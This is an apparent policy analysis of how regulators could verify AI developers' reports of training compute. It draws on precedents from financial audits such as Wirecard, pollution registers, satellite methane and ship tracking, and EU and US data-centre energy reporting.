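Under pressure from investors, Wirecard hired a second audit firm, KPMG, in October 2019. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the partner business or the related bank balances were real. By then, Wirecard claimed that the money was in two banks in the Philippines. In June, EY checked the supposed confirmations with the banks, which replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. The missing €1.9 billion was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

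An auditor of compute reports could make EY's mistake by accepting cloud records that a developer had downloaded. The auditor should get the records directly from the cloud provider, using contact details it has found independently. If the developer rents the chips through an intermediary, the auditor also has to contact the owner of the data centre. Developers shouldn't be able to choose their auditor and dismiss it for asking difficult questions, so the regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the developer.

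Unlike Wirecard, whose accounts listed money that didn't exist, a secretive developer would leave a real cluster out of its report. Writing to the providers on the developer's list would not reveal a provider missing from it. Financial auditors instead look for debts that a company has left out by examining invoices and payments made after the end of the year and checking that the accounts recorded each debt in the right period. A compute auditor could likewise check which declared cluster each of a developer's payments was for. This would miss chips that a parent company or a government supplied free.

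### Millions of taxpayers, a few dozen developers

Financial regulators can learn what an ordinary filing looks like from millions of past ones. A tax authority, for example, can compare a restaurant's profit with those of thousands of similar restaurants. But perhaps only a few dozen companies train frontier models, and their methods change so quickly that last year's runs may be a poor guide to this year's. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a program that flagged unusually small runs could have marked an accurate report as suspicious.

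Small numbers also limit what a regulator can conclude from clean audits. Suppose it audits 20 randomly chosen reports and finds no false ones. If the true rate of false reports were 14 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of that result (0.86²⁰). With 10,000 clean audits, it could rule out any rate above about 0.03 per cent with the same confidence. Neither calculation covers unreported runs.

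A tax authority can also tolerate more noncompliance than a compute regulator can. US taxpayers pay 85 per cent of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time, which is enough to fund most of the government. At the same rate, a compute regulator would receive no reports on three of every 20 frontier runs.

A compute regulator can audit every large developer, whereas a tax authority has too many taxpayers to do the same. It can assign an analyst to each developer, read every filing and compare every large rental with the provider's records. Auditing 30 developers twice a year would require only 60 full audits.

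## What pollution, shipping and data-centre reports have revealed

Outsiders can measure some reported activities without the company's help. They can detect methane beyond the fence of a gas plant, and radar can pick up a steel ship that isn't broadcasting its position. Researchers who compared such measurements with official figures found very large gaps, much of which probably came from activity that the rules left out or let companies estimate. Energy reports from data centres are the closest existing equivalent to a register of computing clusters, and their main problem is that many sites never filed.

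### Two American pollution registers

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, plants in certain industries tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed chemical they released, and the agency publishes the figures for each plant. Only plants with at least ten full-time employees have to report. For most chemicals, they must file if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways.

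The reporting threshold depends on how much of the chemical a plant handles, which its purchase records show, rather than how much escapes. Purchase records would also show whether a computing cluster meets a threshold based on top speed. But the law doesn't require plants to measure their releases, and a plant without measurements can file a reasonable estimate.

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which has collected data since 2010, generally covers sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. According to J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026), it also covers suppliers of fuel and industrial gas whose products would cause that level of emissions. The EPA therefore gets reports from both sellers and users of fuel, as a compute regulator would if it required reports from chip sellers and cluster owners. For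 oil and gas production, all the wells a company runs in a geological basin count as one site, so the company can't avoid reporting by treating each well separately.

### Staying below the threshold

A plant that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 falls below the reporting threshold and can stop filing. Its releases then disappear from the record, although most of them continue. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could account for as much as 40 per cent of the decline in releases that Massachusetts plants reported during the 1990s. Some of these plants may have dropped below a threshold without intending to.

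Evidence of deliberate avoidance is better where crossing a threshold brings heavier duties than reporting. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found signs that American hog farms kept their herds just below the size at which stricter federal water-pollution rules applied. Those rules could require permits and changes to the farm, which cost far more than filling in a form. Developers would likewise have a stronger reason to stay below a compute threshold if it triggered safety tests as well as a report.

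Under the greenhouse gas programme, a site whose annual emissions fall below 25,000 tonnes must normally keep reporting until they have stayed below that level for five years, or below 15,000 tonnes for three. A compute rule could copy this by requiring any developer that has passed 10²⁶ FLOP to report all its runs above 10²⁵ for the next few years. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report GPT-5 as well, if Epoch AI's hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

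### Measuring the emissions directly

*US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the official methane figures with aerial surveys of wells, pipelines and processing plants in six regions that together produced about half of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. The instruments could detect only the larger leaks, so the researchers used a simulation to add the smaller ones.

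They estimated that these regions lost 2.95 per cent of the gas they produced, about three times the rate in the government's national inventory. The losses ranged from 0.75 per cent in one region to 9.63 per cent in another. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of the well sites caused at least half of the emissions from wells.

That last finding helps explain how the official figure could be so low without anyone lying. Companies and the government have estimated much of the methane by counting equipment and multiplying by an average emission rate. If a company has 1,000 wells and the approved rate is 5 tonnes a year per well, it follows the rules by reporting 5,000 tonnes. But if ten of those wells have broken equipment and leak 1,000 tonnes each, the true total is 14,950 tonnes, about three times the reported figure.

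Sherwin and colleagues compared their measurements with the national inventory, which the EPA compiles partly from company reports. Their result is therefore evidence that the official method missed large leaks, but it can't show how many companies filed false figures. Company reports also leave out small producers below the reporting threshold.

A definition of what must be reported can leave out even more than a formula. *Total Organic Carbon Measurements Reveal Major Gaps in Petrochemical Emissions Reporting* (He, Ditto, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) describes aircraft measurements of carbon-based vapour over oil sands sites in Canada that were roughly 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The companies had mainly counted the lighter compounds that the rules required, while the instruments measured the heavier ones too.

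Compute rules could create similar gaps. Suppose a rule lets every developer assume 40 per cent utilisation, and one developer achieves 55 per cent on a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The approved formula gives 8.7 × 10²⁵, which is below an American-style threshold, so the developer lawfully files nothing. A rule should therefore allow default values only when the developer has no measurement, and set them high enough that a developer gains nothing by failing to measure.

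### Signs of false filing

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the Toxics Release Inventory with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the monitors' readings. They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of data, about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not follow this pattern. Invented figures could cause this, but so could crude estimates.

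The evidence from China is more suggestive. The government tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants in 2014, and monitors in the plants' chimneys then recorded lower concentrations. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with satellite data. The satellite data showed a matching fall around plants with looser limits, but not around those with the strictest, where operators had the most to gain from altering or omitting readings.

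Neither study measures how common false filing is. Together with the methane research, they suggest that a regulator should check its own formulas before attributing a gap to dishonesty, and should look hardest for dishonesty where an accurate figure would harm the company most.

### The greenhouse gas programme in 2026

The EPA responded to the methane findings in 2024, before the programme itself came under threat. It adopted rules that require oil and gas companies to use more measurements and to report leaks above 100 kilograms of methane an hour separately. The agency has twice postponed the first reports, which cover 2025.

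Greenhouse gas reports for 2025 were originally due on 31 March 2026. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline to 30 October, and in mid-October the agency moved it again, to 10 March 2027. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that two environmental groups sued on 22 October over the second delay.

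In September 2025, the agency proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of sources. Some oil and gas companies would stay in the programme but would not have to report again until 2034. The proposal was still not final in November 2026, so more than 8,000 sites were still legally required to report, though many of them might never have to do so again.

Companies sometimes want to keep a reporting system that covers them. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes the oil and gas industry as trying to weaken methane reporting while saving the federal system, which it relies on. AI developers might similarly come to value a compute register that let them prove their compliance to customers or foreign governments, though they could still press for it to reveal less.

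Delaying compute reports by a few months could do as much damage as repealing the reporting requirement, because a training run may start and finish in that time. A law could set the filing deadline itself and allow the regulator to extend it only once, for a few weeks.

### Ships that broadcast and ships that don't

Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is moving. Its original purpose was to prevent collisions, but receivers on shore and on satellites also pick up the signals, so anyone can follow a ship that broadcasts them.

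International rules generally require AIS on passenger ships, on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons (a measure of a ship's volume), and on other ships of at least 300 gross tons that sail between countries. Countries mostly set their own rules for fishing vessels. The European Union requires AIS on those longer than 15 metres, and the United States requires it on commercial vessels of about 20 metres or more in its waters. Many other countries require it on fewer vessels or on none.

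Paolo, Kroodsma, Raynor and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea*, measured what the public signals miss, in these steps:

1. They collected satellite images of the world's main coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. These included radar images, which show ships at night and through cloud.
2. They trained software to recognise vessels in the images and judge whether each was fishing.
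3. They matched each detected vessel with any AIS signal from the same place and time.
4. They counted the vessels without a match as not publicly tracked.

Between 72 and 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels in the images had no match in the public signals, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. Seven of every ten fishing vessels in the images were in Asia and only one was in Europe, although the two regions had similar amounts of fishing according to the public signals.

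The figure of about three quarters isn't a rate of lawbreaking, because nobody can say exactly how many of the missing vessels had a duty to broadcast. A radar image doesn't show a vessel's flag, so the researchers could not check each one against its own country's rules. Vessels from countries without an AIS rule had no duty to broadcast, and neither did European vessels of 15 metres or less. Others may have broadcast signals that no satellite received. Many also report their positions to their own government through a separate, confidential system.

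Vessels that deliberately stop broadcasting appear to be a smaller part of the problem. *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (Welch, Clavelle, White and colleagues, 2022) identified more than 55,000 suspected cases between 2017 and 2019, in which vessels stopped broadcasting for no apparent technical reason. It estimated that these hid up to 6 per cent of the activity of fishing vessels that use AIS. The study covered only waters more than 50 nautical miles from shore and could not include vessels that never broadcast, so its figure can't simply be subtracted from the three quarters.

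A regulator that compares a map of AI data centres with a register of clusters will have the same difficulty. Some unmatched sites will have been left out illegally, but others will be below the threshold, hold no AI chips or belong to someone the law doesn't cover. The register should therefore include confirmed exemptions as well as reportable clusters, so that officials can tell which sites nobody has yet explained.

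### The European data-centre reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres to report their energy and water use every year. The requirement applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100 chips. Operators file with a national authority or directly into a European Commission database. According to EUDCA, the industry's European association, the first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and covered 2023. Since 2025, operators have had to file by 15 May for the previous calendar year.

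Coverage in the first round was poor. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by consultants and research institutes, counted reports from 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 per cent. It included every report filed by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
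|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| All EU countries | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Germany, which had its own law requiring reports from sites above 300 kilowatts, supplied 44 per cent of all filings. In the rest of the EU, only a quarter of the estimated sites filed. Six countries supplied no usable data at all.

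The 35 per cent is uncertain because the estimated total of 2,199 sites came from sources such as a commercial website on which data centres list themselves voluntarily. Nobody knew how many of those sites were large enough to have to report. Of the sites that filed, 608 said they were above 500 kilowatts. If only half of the estimated total were that large, the share that reported would be about 55 per cent. The regulator couldn't calculate the actual compliance rate because it had no reliable list of the sites that had to report.

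Governments were responsible for many of the missing reports. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that by the end of January 2025, most countries had not finished the first round and 21 had not passed the necessary national legislation. Three countries had not appointed anyone to run the process, so operators there could not file.

Colocation data centres, where one company runs the building and its tenants own the computers, caused another gap in the reports. The rules required the operator to collect information about computing equipment and data traffic from the tenants. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data centres, called this requirement "unworkable". A compute rule should require the chips' owners to report, and require the operator to provide only a list of tenants and the power each one uses.

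Some of the reports were also wrong. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* describes sites that reported more electricity for their computers than for the whole building, which is impossible. The Commission's averages suggest less obvious errors. The average site reported 17.1 megawatts of installed computing equipment but used only 19.8 gigawatt-hours in the year, equivalent to a constant 2.3 megawatts. The medians are much closer, at 1.3 megawatts installed and 0.9 megawatts used. A few entries in the wrong unit could explain this, although some sites may have been nearly empty and not every site answered both questions. Software could flag such entries while the operator is filling in the form.

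It is unclear what share of sites filed in the second round, which covered 2024. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that confidentiality concerns "compromised" the round and that problems with data quality persisted.

Outsiders can check very little of the data. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists asked for it in all 27 EU member states. Some authorities said they didn't have it, and others said it was confidential. In the Netherlands, one of the more open countries, only 44 of the 186 data centres above 500 kilowatts had public figures for electricity use, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*.

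In September 2026, the Commission adopted a rating scheme that will give each reporting site a public label from August 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The label will grade the site's efficiency without stating its total electricity use, according to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026). The main measure is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A 1-megawatt office server room and a 500-megawatt AI site could therefore receive the same grade.

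### American surveys and bills

The United States has no comparable reporting requirement yet. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the government's energy statistics, tried to survey cryptocurrency mines in 2024 under emergency powers. Kearney reports that the EIA stopped after two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive.

The agency has moved more cautiously with data centres. In March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It asked each company about the energy use and equipment of at least one site, so a company with ten sites could describe only one. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the agency planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were due to end by 30 September. The agency would first have to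 publish the plan and take public comments, which should make the survey slower to start but easier to defend in court.

H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, would go further. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes its main provisions:

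- It would cover any site, or connected group of sites, that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts.
- Operators would report their environmental impacts to the EPA each year, and the agency would publish the reports except for confidential business information.
- If an operator failed to file, the agency would first ask it to correct this. It could impose a penalty once the report was six months late, but the bill sets no amount.

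The limit is close to the power that a cluster of H100s at the 2024 American threshold would need, so an equally fast cluster of the more efficient B300s would probably not have to report. The bill also provides no extra money, so the EPA would have to find staff for a new register while it is trying to close most of an existing one.

Other bills in the U.S. Congress would create parts of such a system. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* would require operators to report energy and water use. The *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department survey the resources that data centres consume. H.R. 9372 would set common standards for measuring energy and water use, and a House committee approved it 34 to 1, according to E&E News' *House committee advances data center study bill*. Senator Mark Warner would tie tax benefits to disclosure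 and efficiency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would give companies a financial reason to file, but those that didn't need the tax benefit could choose not to.

### Could energy reports reveal AI clusters?

Energy reports could help a regulator find data centres that might house AI chips. In the first European round, 55 sites reported more than 10 megawatts of installed computing equipment, few enough for an official to ask each operator whether it has such chips. Operators also have less reason to hide from an energy survey than from a rule that triggers safety duties, so the reports could reveal clusters missing from a compute register.

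The reports contain much less about what the computers do.

| What a compute regulator needs | EU energy reports | H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|
| Location and operator | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the site has AI chips | Not directly | Yes, since only AI sites are covered |
| Number and type of chips | No | Not specified |
| Tenants using the chips | No | Not specified |
| Individual training runs | No | No |
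| Timing | By 15 May of the following year | Once a year |

The European form covers the capacity of a site's servers, but operators can measure it in different ways. The Uptime Institute recommended separate figures for ordinary servers and for those with graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. That would be a simple way to identify likely AI sites. The European Commission has instead been moving towards a shorter form. Its March 2026 draft, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, drops the figures on data traffic, partly because some operators had difficulty reporting them. The traffic figures might have been a weak clue that a site was used for training, since a site used only for training exchanges less data with the outside world than one that serves customers.

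Even an accurate annual total could not identify a training run. A site that draws a steady 50 megawatts uses 438 gigawatt-hours a year. If it drew 10 per cent more during a 60-day run, the annual total would rise by 7.2 gigawatt-hours, or less than 2 per cent, and a hot summer could raise it by a similar amount. The report would also come late, since a European cluster that opened in January 2026 would not have to appear in the database until May 2027.

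The EU scheme also exempts sites that serve only defence and civil protection, so it leaves out the government clusters that a civilian compute regulator would find hardest to detect.

A government could make these reports far more useful by adding a few questions. It could ask operators of sites above 10 megawatts for the number of AI chips of each type, the size of the largest group of chips connected by a fast network, and the name of each tenant that uses more than a tenth of the power. Operators of new sites would answer before opening instead of waiting for the annual deadline. The law would also have to give the compute regulator access to the answers, because an energy agency that has promised confidentiality may otherwise have to refuse to share them.
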